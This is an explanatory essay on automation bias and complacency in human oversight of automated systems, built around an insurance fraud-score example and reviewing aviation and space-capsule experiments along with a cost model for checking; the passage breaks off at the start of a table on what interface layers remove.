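# Automation bias and distance from the facts: how interfaces weaken human oversight of automated decisions

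## What is automation bias, and what stands between an overseer and the facts?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. Researchers first studied it in aviation in the 1990s, when cockpit computers had begun to monitor the instruments and recommend actions to the crew. The same problem now arises wherever an organisation lets software make judgements or take actions and appoints a person, the overseer, to notice and correct its errors. This arrangement is often called a "human in the loop".

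In an ordinary insurance case, a pipe bursts in a customer's kitchen on 3 May, and she writes the date on the claim form as 03/05. The insurer's software reads the month first and stores the date as 5 March. That is four days after her policy began on 1 March, and a claim so soon after cover starts is a common warning sign of fraud. A second program compares the claim with past ones and gives it a fraud score of 82 out of 100. The claims officer's screen shows the customer's name, the sum claimed, the number 82 in red and the words "refer to investigation". It doesn't show the customer's file, which contains the plumber's invoice with "3 May" written out in full, and the officer refers the claim.

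Whether this is automation bias depends on facts that a log of the officer's decisions would not contain, such as whether she could open the file and what she would have decided without a score.

### A way of deciding and its results

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, two American psychologists who worked on the problem with NASA, gave automation bias its usual definition in 1996. A person shows the bias when they use a machine's signals as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a heuristic being a mental short cut. The definition concerns how a person reaches a decision, not whether the decision is right. An officer who presses whatever button the screen recommends therefore shows the bias on every claim, including the many on which the recommendation is correct.

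Skitka, in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on five studies, separates two kinds of error that appear when the system is wrong. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the automated system did not flag it. For example, a staged burglary gets a score of 12, shown in green, and the officer pays the claim without noticing that the receipts for the stolen goods are dated after the break-in. A commission error happens when a person follows wrong automated advice although other available evidence contradicts it. The flood claim is an example if the officer had access to the file. Skitka's wording covers both the person who never looks at the contrary evidence and the person who sees it but follows the system anyway. Nobody could tell these two cases apart from a log of decisions, but they need different fixes. Putting the invoice on the screen might help the first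 person but not the second.

People also miss things without a machine, so a count of errors means little unless we know how well the same people do the same task without the system. In her first experiment, Skitka compared volunteers who had an automated monitoring aid with volunteers who had none, which let her measure how much the aid added to the number of missed events. She made no such comparison for commission errors, reasoning that nobody can follow a wrong directive if no aid has issued one. That is fair for her task, in which people pressed buttons in response to gauges, but less fair for claims work, where an officer without a score might have suspected the flood too. A study could count how often officers do.

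Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants. An officer who opens one file in fifty is complacent if the score is wrong on one claim in ten, but may be sensible if it is wrong on one in a hundred thousand. Calling someone complacent therefore requires a judgement about how much checking would have been enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be as well as how often the system fails.

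Over-reliance is the outcome in which a person accepts the system's output when it is wrong, whatever the cause. Appropriate reliance is the desired outcome, and it requires both accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose the score recommends the right decision on 90 claims out of 100. An officer who always follows it gets 90 right and over-relies on the other ten. A more suspicious colleague catches eight of those ten errors but also rejects twelve correct recommendations, so she over-relies far less but gets only 86 right. Neither accuracy alone nor the rate at which people overrule the system shows this difference.

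Automation bias and over-reliance can each occur without the other. An officer who reads the whole file carefully, misjudges it and agrees with a wrong score has over-relied on the score without using it as a short cut. Another officer may follow the score blindly for a month, but if the score is right every time, her bias produces no errors. An experiment that counts only how often people accept wrong advice therefore measures over-reliance. To show that automation bias was the cause, the experimenter also needs evidence such as a record of what people looked at before they decided, or at least a baseline of how they decide without the advice.

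Definitions vary in the literature. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who sorted people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse, define misuse as over-reliance. They write that it can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions, which makes over-reliance a cause rather than an effect. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Its concern is that the bias erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. The definition is adequate for that purpose, but it does not separate the habit from its result.

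Researchers also disagree about which errors count as automation bias. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, separates the terms by the machine's mistake. Incorrect advice triggers automation bias, and missing advice reveals complacency. A pilot who overlooks an engine fault because no alert sounded is complacent by that definition, but by Skitka's he has made an omission error, one of the two kinds of error that automation bias produces. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, follows Skitka in assigning both errors to automation bias. It also treats bias and complacency as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central. The overlap is probably real, and it means that two studies reporting a rate of "automation bias" may have counted different events, so what the experimenters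 scored is a better guide than the label.

### From the event to the person

In Skitka's first experiment, the aid's messages appeared on the same screen as the gauges, and she told the volunteers that the gauges were always accurate. Anyone who doubted a message could check it by looking at the gauges. Few overseers outside a laboratory can check so easily. Information about an event usually passes through a sensor or written record, then some processing, then a display before it reaches them.

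A layer is anything along that chain that selects, converts or summarises facts before the overseer sees them. The underlying evidence is whatever the system's output was made from: readings, images, records, or the events themselves. The flood claim passed through at least four layers:

1. The customer turned a wet kitchen into a few boxes on a form.
2. The form-reading program turned ink into a stored date.
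3. The scoring program turned that date and many other entries into one number.
4. The screen turned the number into a colour and a recommendation.

The first of these was a person. A layer does not have to involve a computer, since a colleague's memo can stand between an overseer and a file just as a program's summary can.

The error entered at the second step, and everything after it worked as designed. A high score was the correct output for a date of 5 March, so an engineer who tested only the scoring program would find no fault in it. An officer could not find the error by studying the score of 82, because the score does not show the date. She would have to check a source that predates the error, which here means the invoice, or the customer's handwriting together with some knowledge of how people in that country write dates.

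The officer was not there when the kitchen flooded, and even the full file shows the flood only through layers such as photographs and invoices. It is therefore unrealistic to expect an overseer to work without layers. Layers also make the work possible, since nobody can read every file in a large insurer or watch every valve in a power station. For any particular system, it is useful to know how far back toward the facts the overseer can go and how much effort each step takes. Scores, alerts, summaries and reports differ a good deal in both respects.

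Distance from the evidence also changes which of the earlier terms apply. A commission error requires other *available* evidence. If the insurer keeps the file in a department that the claims officer cannot reach, she has nothing to check the score against, so accepting a wrong score is over-reliance but not a commission error. Over-reliance covers any wrong acceptance, whatever the cause. Her employer may see her agree with the score many times in a row and attribute this to trust or laziness, when she had no means of disagreeing.

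### Four functions that a system can take over

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to carry out. The program that reads forms fits this definition, since clerks used to read them. The fraud score fits less well, since no officer ever compared one claim with several million others. People now use the term more broadly, to include systems like the fraud score.

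"Automated" is in any case too coarse a word for a system that does some parts of a job and leaves others. An older scheme, by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, arranged automation on a single ladder of ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single ladder with four broad functions, each of which a designer can automate to any degree from fully manual to fully automatic. The functions are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. In the insurance office the two ends of each scale might look like this:

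| Function | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The officer reads every document in the file | Software extracts dates and sums, and the officer sees only those |
| Analysing it | The officer weighs the claim against others she has handled | Software computes a fraud score |
| Choosing an action | The officer decides whether to pay, refuse or investigate | Software selects one course and the officer confirms it |
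| Carrying it out | The officer writes the letter and orders the payment | Software pays or refuses unless someone stops it |

One system can sit at a different point on each scale. The system that handled the flood claim did nearly all of the gathering and analysing, recommended an action, and left the last step to a person. The officer made her choice at the third function, but it rested on what the first two had delivered, and she had no part in those. The insurer could still say truthfully that a person makes every decision. Descriptions of human oversight tend to focus on who chooses and who carries out the action, but a layer between the overseer and the facts has most of its effect earlier, during gathering and analysis.

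Parasuraman and colleagues held that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They therefore argued that designers should judge a proposed degree of automation first by how it affects the performance of the people who work with it, and second by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its decisions. This order is unusual, since most people would ask about a system's accuracy first. If the remaining errors do little harm, an accurate system may still be the better choice even when its overseer cannot spot them. The order looks much more reasonable when one of those errors can bring down an aircraft.

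An AI agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, can take over all four functions at once. It may also write the report that its overseer uses to learn what it did.

### What an overseer needs in order to correct an error

To correct an error, an overseer needs access to the evidence, the skill to read it, time, and the authority to overrule the system. If any of these is missing, errors will get through however alert the overseer is. Automation bias in the strict sense is failing to check even when all four are present. The two situations look alike in a log of decisions, so anyone attributing errors to automation bias should first rule out missing conditions.

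To have access to the facts, the officer needs permission to open the file, she has to know that it exists, and what she finds there has to be independent of the mistake she is looking for. Suppose the insurer adds a written summary of each claim, and the program that writes it uses the same stored date as the score. The summary will describe a flood on 5 March and agree with the score, and the officer may well take the agreement as confirmation.

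The skill required is narrower than general competence at the job. If officers working alone judge 70 claims in 100 correctly and the score is right on 90, an officer who always substitutes her own opinion will make more errors than the score. She needs to be able to tell which ten claims the score got wrong. An officer who is less accurate than the score overall may still be able to do this, because she can read a plumber's handwriting or knows that a particular street floods every spring. It is also quite possible that she cannot, and her employer will not find out by asking her.

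Time is the easiest of the four to quantify. An officer with a quota of 40 claims an hour has ninety seconds for each. If a file takes ten minutes to read, she can read only six in an hour, with no time left for the other 34. Suppose the score is wrong on four of the 40 claims and reading a file always reveals the error. If she picks six files at random, she will catch an average of 0.6 errors an hour. To catch more, she has to pick files where the score is more likely to be wrong, but often the score is the only information on the screen that she can use to choose.

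An overseer can have formal authority that is hard to use in practice. The officer's contract may let her overrule any recommendation, but if her manager asks for a written justification when she disagrees and none when she agrees, each disagreement takes ten minutes and slightly harms her standing. She also needs to be able to intervene before the decision takes effect. If she finds the invoice after the refusal letter has gone out, she can apologise to the customer and reopen the claim, but the customer may already have borrowed the money to replace her kitchen floor.

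## What did the first experiments find?

Automation bias in the strict sense can occur only when people can check the machine. In the late 1990s, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, created those conditions with 80 undergraduates and a simple flight simulator.

### The same flight with and without an aid

Each student sat alone at a screen divided into quarters. In one quarter, the student used a joystick to keep a moving circle lined up with a symbol for the aircraft. This task was continuous and needed the most attention. Another quarter showed a map, where a pink square moved slowly from left to right. Whenever the square touched a triangle, the student pressed one of two buttons, depending on the triangle's colour, as if radioing a position to the ground. A third quarter showed four gauges. If one entered its red zone, the student pressed the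 button for that gauge. If three did so at once, the student pressed a reset button. An uncorrected gauge returned to normal after ten seconds.

Half the students worked with these displays alone. The other half also had an automated monitoring aid, which used the remaining quarter of the screen to announce events and recommend which button to press. Skitka warned them that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, whereas the gauges and the map were always accurate. In a questionnaire at the end, everyone in the aided group still remembered that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

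After two practice runs of five minutes, each student flew eight trials of just over eight minutes, with 100 events in all. The aid handled 88 of them correctly. On six it gave no message although something had happened, and on another six it recommended an action that the gauges or the map contradicted. Each aided student therefore had six opportunities for an omission error and six for a commission error. Skitka reports these averages:

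| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the six that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of six | 3.92 | (no directives) |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The second row shows the most important result, because both groups faced the same six events on the same gauges. Students without an aid missed almost none of them, so the events were not hard to see. Skitka counted any button press as noticing, even the wrong one, so the 2.44 missed events are ones to which the student did not react at all.

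Aided students varied widely in how many of the wrong directives they followed. Of the 39 in the analysis, one followed none of the six, nine followed five and nine followed all six.

These students underestimated the aid. Afterwards they said it had announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its directives had been correct, when the true figure was 94% for both. They still followed about two thirds of its wrong directives, which suggests that telling people a system makes mistakes may not be enough to prevent automation bias.

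Students also followed more of the aid's wrong directives if they agreed that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map, with a correlation of 0.66. They answered after the flight, so some may have been describing how they had behaved rather than a belief that had caused that behavior.

Skitka's table also shows negative correlations between students' errors and the share of events they thought the aid had got wrong. Students who thought the aid failed more often tended to make fewer errors, as one would expect. Skitka writes that the students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and she calls the overall picture somewhat contradictory, probably because she misread the scale.

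### Did the aid help or hurt?

The aided students gave about five more correct responses per 100 events than the unaided ones. Yet Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) write in the abstract of their journal article on the work, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, that participants in non-automated settings "out-performed" those with a very reliable but imperfect aid.

The two publications almost certainly describe the same experiment. Aviation Today, a trade publication that covered the article in 2000, says the sample was 80 student volunteers. It reports that those with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3%, and that the error rate on false prompts was 65%. These percentages match 2.44, 0.18 and 3.92 out of six.

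The disagreement comes from counting different events. On the 88 ordinary events, aided students gave 11.18 more correct responses than unaided ones. On the other twelve they gave 6.19 fewer, for a net gain of 4.99. (The unaided group's total implies that Skitka counted it as correct on nearly all twelve, including the six on which it had no wrong directive to resist.) The sentence in the abstract is therefore true for the events on which the aid failed, but not for the flight as a whole.

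The NASA report's abstract and discussion give the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but the students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, which makes their accuracy 59%. The 65% figure is the share of wrong directives that they followed.

Whether the aid helped therefore depends on how often it failed, and the experimenters chose that rate. If the aid had failed on roughly 20 of every 100 events instead of 12, and students had behaved the same way, its advantage would have disappeared. The result also depends on how much harm each mistake does. The totals count all mistakes equally, but if a mistake on one of the twelve events where the aid failed did twice as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary event, the students without an aid would have done better overall. This is plausible in a cockpit, where the situations that a warning system handles badly may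 well be the unusual and dangerous ones.

The students also added little to the aid's total score. Someone who followed every recommendation without looking at a gauge would have scored 88, and the students scored 88.67. They caught between five and six of the aid's twelve failures, but lost almost as many points by mishandling events that it had announced correctly. An employer who looked only at the total could conclude that the human check was worthless, although the students had caught nearly half of the failures.

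The aid also did not free the students to do better at their other task. Their joystick tracking was no more accurate than that of the group without the aid, and both groups rated the work as equally difficult.

### Steady and changing reliability

Several years earlier, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues at the Catholic University of America had studied a different influence on monitoring, whether the machine's performance ever changed. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that a person who keeps meeting a device in the same circumstances makes up their mind about it early and then stops reconsidering. If so, people should watch a machine less closely when it fails at a constant rate than when its reliability varies.

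Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested this on 24 adults, who did a tracking task and managed an aircraft's fuel by hand while software monitored four meters. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the software detected a fault, a red light came on and the software corrected it within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the meter and press a key. The researchers asked participants to focus on the tracking and the fuel, but also told them that the software was not completely reliable and they had to catch whatever it missed.

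The software's reliability stayed constant for one group. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of these people and nine for the other half. For the second group, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In every later block, the people with changing reliability caught significantly more of the faults that the software had missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate in the constant group stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off. The constant group then improved but still did not catch up, although it had been just as good at spotting faults by hand during training. The group with changing reliability caught more faults without doing worse at tracking.

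To the researchers' surprise, people in the constant group whose software missed seven faults in every block caught no larger a share of those faults than people whose software missed two. This looks like complacency, because one would expect people to watch the worse system more closely. But there were only about six people at each level, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference.

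Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 participants in total, probably including the original 24. The gap between constant and changing reliability became substantial after about 20 minutes. When people had no task other than watching the meters, detection was very efficient and changes in reliability made no difference.

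That finding limits how much we can blame on trust, because the participants monitored imperfect software well when they had no other tasks. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review, concludes from the wider literature that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Skitka's students, who had to operate a joystick continuously, also had a competing task. A company that tests its overseers when they have no other duties may get much better results than it will see on a working day.

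### Airline pilots and a fire that was not there

Undergraduates with ten minutes of practice might be unusually easy to mislead, so Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in a study published in 1998. The pilots flew simulated flights in a "glass cockpit", where computer screens replace most of the dials.

Aviation Today describes the best-known part of these trials, in which pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. While preparing, they were reminded that five indicators besides the alert message could help them confirm an engine fire. The aircraft's alerting system then falsely reported an engine fire, and virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running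 would be safer.

The pilots themselves said that shutting down the engine was the riskier choice, so it is difficult to defend them on the grounds that ignoring a real fire is far worse than losing one engine unnecessarily. They knew the rule they broke, so more training in it would probably not have helped much.

The trials cannot show how many pilots would have made the same mistake without the automated message. Aviation Today calls the later student experiment the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help, so the pilot study had no such baseline. The article also mentions separate research in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists. That suggests the equipment affects what crews do, but the article gives no details of the emergency, so it is unclear which group acted correctly.

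Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that had never appeared. A pilot who shut down the engine might sincerely report having seen other signs of fire. This is a serious problem for any organisation that checks its oversight by asking the overseers, because a claims officer could honestly but mistakenly say that she had looked at the file.

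The researchers had hoped that accountability would help, because people who expect to justify their decisions often think more carefully. Making some pilots accountable in the experiment had no significant effect on their performance. But when the researchers went back through the data, they found that pilots who *felt* accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors.

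*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) is probably an early account of the same pilot experiment, alongside a parallel one with students. It reports that, in both groups, feeling responsible was associated with checking. Its abstract leaves out whether the imposed accountability worked, so a reader could easily take it as evidence that holding people responsible makes them check. The later abstract gives little support for that. Conscientiousness may lead pilots both to feel responsible and to check their instruments, in which case an employer could not get them to check by telling them they are responsible.

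### From the simulator to the workplace

The pilot trials suggest that automation bias is not limited to students, and the 2010 review also finds both complacency and automation bias in naive and expert participants. But the size of the effect may differ between students and professionals. Skitka's students took part for course credit and faced no penalty for mistakes. Professionals have more to lose and know the equipment better, but they have also had years to get used to warnings that turn out to be right. We can't tell from the student figures which of these influences is stronger, so it would be a mistake to quote 41% or 65% as the rate at which people in general miss events or make errors with automation.

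The failure rates were artificial too. Twelve failures in about 67 minutes is one every five and a half minutes, and Parasuraman's software missed between two and seven faults every ten minutes. An airline would ground an aircraft with a warning system that bad. Experimenters need frequent failures to have something to count, but people may behave differently when a system fails once a year. They would have less reason to check and less practice at finding errors, so they might miss a larger share of the failures. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could still limit performance with software between 99% and 100% reliable, but they did not test software that good.

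At work, unlike in Skitka's experiment, the gauges can be wrong too. If a warning system reports a fire and the temperature gauge looks normal, the gauge may have failed, so it could be reasonable to believe the warning.

Finally, the student experiment recorded which buttons people pressed but not where they looked, so it cannot distinguish students who never looked at the gauge from those who saw it but believed the aid. To find out which was happening, Skitka then ran three studies with written scenarios that made the automated and ordinary information equally visible.

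## Why do people stop checking?

If a claims officer refers the flood claim even though the plumber's invoice contradicts the score, she may never have opened the file. She may have read "3 May" on the invoice and decided that the score was more likely to be right. Or she may have looked at the invoice without registering the date. In all three cases she makes a commission error. In the third, even a record of which files she had opened would wrongly suggest that she had checked the claim properly.

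### When both sources are in plain view

Skitka's written scenarios did not require students to look for anything. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine airliner, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The on-board computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student first answered questions to show they had understood this, then made 18 choices about which engine to turn off. For each choice, Skitka stated how often the computer and the gauges were right and whether the nearest airport was close or far.

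These students sided with the computer about as often as with the gauges. If people discount gauges when a computer contradicts them, the students should have favored the computer. Skitka scored each choice as +1 for the computer and −1 for the gauges, and the average was 0.01. Students mostly followed the more reliable source, and they split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. She found averages just as close to zero when 69 students considered a car whose computer and gauges disagreed about the oil pressure, and when 61 considered a nuclear reactor that might be overheating.

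Skitka concluded that the people in her flight simulator had probably failed to look at the gauges, since people who knew what the gauges showed did not dismiss them. The inference is reasonable, but the scenarios made good judgement unusually easy because the students had no joystick to operate and knew exactly how reliable each source was. An overseer at work seldom knows that. The averages also hide differences between people. In the airliner study, one cluster of students leaned towards the computer and another towards the gauges. Some people may habitually discount gauges while others discount computers, and these habits would cancel out in an average.

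The scenarios also revealed a bias toward action. In the flight simulator, the aid's wrong messages always recommended doing something, while the gauges often implied doing nothing. Skitka therefore varied which source called for action in the car and reactor studies, and students tended to side with that source. In the reactor study, the average was +0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated one. The preference was stronger when an overheating core could release radiation. In the car study, it appeared when the driver could stop in a safe neighbourhood but not when the neighbourhood was dangerous. Some of the simulator errors may therefore reflect a preference for acting when in doubt, whatever the source of the advice.

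### Opening the readings without taking them in

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied what people look at before they follow wrong advice. They used a simulation that hid every reading until someone clicked on it and logged which readings each person opened.

Fifty-six engineering students supervised the life-support system of a space capsule. When an alarm sounded, they had to identify the fault and send the right repair order, while also recording carbon dioxide levels every minute and responding to an icon that appeared at random. Fourteen worked without help. The other 42 had an aid that proposed a diagnosis, and for some of them it also recommended actions or carried them out once the student agreed. All the students had trained for several hours and passed a test. The experimenters warned those with an aid that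 it was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

The aid diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly and the next one wrongly. Eighteen of the 42 students with the aid followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without it identified the same fault correctly. This suggests that the aid caused most of the commission errors. Skitka's student experiment had no unaided baseline for these errors. How much the aid did beyond making the diagnosis had no significant effect on the number of errors.

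Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings they needed to test it and seven had not. An employer who judged them by the log would have credited most of them with a complete check.

The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Those who missed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the readings without taking them in, but accepted that the timings could not prove it.

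In a second experiment with 88 students, they therefore stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Eleven had accepted it. Six of these had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly, and three of those four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much too low. The remaining student could describe all the contrary evidence but could not give a clear reason for following the aid anyway. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, all but four could recall everything they had checked.

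Four people are too few to firmly establish a new kind of error. Some of them may also have noticed the low flow and then misremembered it to fit their decision, as Mosier's airline pilots "remembered" signs of fire that had never appeared. But the questions came immediately after the decision, which left little time for memory to change. Manzey and colleagues also mention an eye-tracking study in which pilots looked at the indicator showing their autopilot's mode and still got the mode wrong.

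The proportions may well differ elsewhere. In two earlier studies with the same task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of those who did had not fully checked it. Discounting seems to be the rarest of the three routes in this task, where the readings clearly contradicted the aid. It may be more common where the evidence is ambiguous.

### How attention drifts away

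According to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, people leave readings unopened, or open them without taking them in, because they have withdrawn their attention from the automated task. People can keep clicking through a routine after they have stopped thinking about what it shows them.

Manzey and colleagues describe how this could develop. Each time the aid is right, the user trusts it a little more and checks a little less. Because the aid is usually right, checking less usually has no bad consequences, which encourages the user to cut back further. A failure has the opposite effect, and the researchers expected a single failure to outweigh many successes.

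The second experiment supported the part about failures. Half the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start. When the aid failed at the end of the session, two of those 44 students followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. Among students who worked with the aid for two hours, trust recovered from the early failure after about 20 correct diagnoses, but checking did not decline as trust returned. Those who had seen the early failure still opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for those who had not.

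The evidence that attention declines gradually was weaker. Among students with no experience of failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. If attention had declined steadily, more students should have followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. The groups were small, and two hours is short compared with years in a control room, so attention may still decline gradually at work.

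### What a check is worth

Attention is limited, and people may have good reasons to spend it elsewhere. A simple model shows when. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, *L* the loss that finding it prevents, and *c* the cost of checking. On average a check saves e × d × L, so it pays when

e × d × L > c.

Suppose a wrong decision on a claim costs 100 pounds, and looking at the invoice takes one pound's worth of the officer's time and reveals 80% of errors. The table shows the calculation for this case and then for other conditions.

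| Situation | e | d | L | c | Average saving per check | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score is wrong on one claim in 20 | 5% | 0.8 | 100 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| The score is wrong on one claim in 100 | 1% | 0.8 | 100 | 1 | 0.8 | No |
| As in the first row, but the evidence is hard to reach | 5% | 0.4 | 100 | 4 | 2 | No |
| As in the first row, but the officer bears only a tenth of the loss | 5% | 0.8 | 10 | 1 | 0.4 | Not for her |

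In the second row, 1,000 claims contain ten errors. Checking every claim would cost 1,000 pounds and save 800 pounds by catching eight of the errors. An officer who stops checking as the score improves is therefore acting sensibly, even though some customers will suffer from errors she could have found. If a wrong decision cost 10,000 pounds instead of 100, each check would save 80 pounds on average and she should check every time.

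In the third row, checking is no longer worthwhile, although the score is no more accurate than in the first. The error rate must exceed 10% to justify looking, compared with 1.25% when the invoice was easy to find. The space-capsule experiment offers some support for such an effect. Students opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when two were enough to test a diagnosis and 93.1% when they needed three or four. When they also had to operate the controls and watch what happened, they completed 91.1% of the steps. Students whose aid carried out repairs for them cut back most on these difficult checks, usually by skipping the work with the controls. However, the decline is small, and the faults that took more work to check may also have been more confusing.

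In the last row, the insurer or its customers bear most of the loss, so checking is worthwhile for them but not for the officer. Skitka's students were an extreme case. They lost nothing by making mistakes, which may be why they followed so many wrong directives.

The model assumes that the officer knows *e*, but she can learn it only by checking. Once she stops, a wrongly referred claim looks like any other, and she will not notice if the score becomes less accurate. An occasional check is therefore worth more than it saves on that claim.

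Checking can also do harm, because a person may overrule a correct output. If the officer's checks in the first row wrongly overturned 4% of the correct recommendations, at 100 pounds each, these mistakes would cost an average of 3.80 pounds per claim, nearly all of the 4 pounds that a check saves.

### When corrections take effort

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran an experiment that tests several parts of this model. They asked 2,784 online workers to review figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure, and was asked whether the figure was correct. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Four of the other seven were wrong, and the researchers scored only the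 answers to those seven.

Half the workers could reject one of the AI's figures with a click. The others also had to enter the correct value, and they rejected fewer figures. They let more errors through, as one would expect if people avoid extra work, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though that difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for the workers' characteristics. The result looks more like reluctance to say "incorrect" than reduced engagement, which is how Beck and colleagues describe it in their abstract. Having to find the right value may also have shown some workers that the AI's figure was correct.

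Everyone had the same table to check, so the additional effort here was in correcting an error. This effort, *r*, is needed only when a check finds an error, so the condition for checking becomes e × d × (L − r) > c. If *r* is greater than the officer's own share of the loss, she has no selfish reason to correct even an error she has already found. Having to justify every disagreement in writing could put her in this position, even if the file was easy to open.

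Two other predictions of the model received little support. The model predicts that people who see errors early will expect more of them and check more carefully, but starting with three wrong figures made no clear difference to later answers. The workers may not have realised that those figures were wrong. In the space-capsule simulation, students found out when a repair was wrong because the warning light stayed red.

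Offering a bonus for accuracy, which should also encourage checking, did not improve performance. The bonus was 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of workers, on top of a £1.95 fee, so it averaged 7.5 pence per person. This result is weak evidence about the effect of a substantial incentive.

Workers' chance of finding an error depended heavily on the type of error. They caught 82% of slips such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Only 21% of workers accepted a correct figure in one table that was difficult to recognise as correct. More effort might not have helped on these last two kinds of items, since the workers may have lacked the knowledge to judge them.

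Among the about 1,200 workers who had answered a questionnaire on their attitudes to AI a week earlier, those with a more favourable view let more errors through. Sceptics rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall. Much of their advantage came from the design, because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. If the AI made one mistake in 100, the same suspicion would lead mostly to false corrections. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so there is no way to tell how many of the errors the suggestions caused.

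### Complacency or good sense?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, argued that researchers were too quick to call people complacent. Someone with several instruments to watch cannot look at all of them at once, so even the best schedule for checking them will miss some faults. A missed fault therefore does not prove that a person monitored too little. To show that, a researcher has to work out how often someone following the best schedule would have looked, and then show that the person looked less often.

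Manzey and colleagues tried to meet this demand by working out in advance which readings each diagnosis required. By that standard, their students checked rather well. Over time they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not required, while still opening about 93.5% of the required ones. The researchers call this optimisation.

Their standard assumes, though, that an ideal monitor would check every diagnosis completely, and the cost model could justify checking less. Still, 18 correct diagnoses in a row are weak evidence that a system is reliable, because one that was wrong one time in ten would produce such a run about 15% of the time. Students who skipped readings were taking a larger risk than their experience of the aid could justify, unless they cared little about the result.

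The main reply to Moray and Inagaki is that people follow an aid even when the contrary evidence is in front of them. In the first experiment, 11 students followed the wrong diagnosis after opening every necessary reading, so they cannot have followed it to avoid opening the readings. A defender of sensible sampling could answer that most of the effort lay in comparing the readings with the diagnosis. But it makes little sense to open readings and then not think about them, unless the aim is only to comply with an instruction to check, as it may have been for some of the students.

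This reply has a limit, because Skitka's students showed no general preference for the computer once they had understood both sources. People may never take in evidence that is on the screen. The experiments give good reason to doubt that people always divide their attention sensibly, but much less reason to think that they knowingly follow a machine when the evidence contradicts it.

The dispute also depends on whose losses count, because an ideal monitor needs a value for *L*. The officer in the last row of the table would use ten pounds, while her employer would use 100. She is therefore right not to check by her own figures, but complacent by her employer's. If nothing else changed, checking would be worthwhile for her only if she bore more than a quarter of the loss, or if the cost of a check fell from one pound to less than 40 pence.

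## What does a layer take away from the person who must check?

The claims officer could decide whether checking the file was worth her time because the file was available to her. Some layers make a check take more effort, and others make it impossible, so incentives would not help. To tell them apart, we need to know what kind of information each layer removes.

| Loss | What the layer does | In the insurance office | What would restore the information |
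|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Leaves some facts out | The screen omits the plumber's invoice | A way to open what the screen omits |
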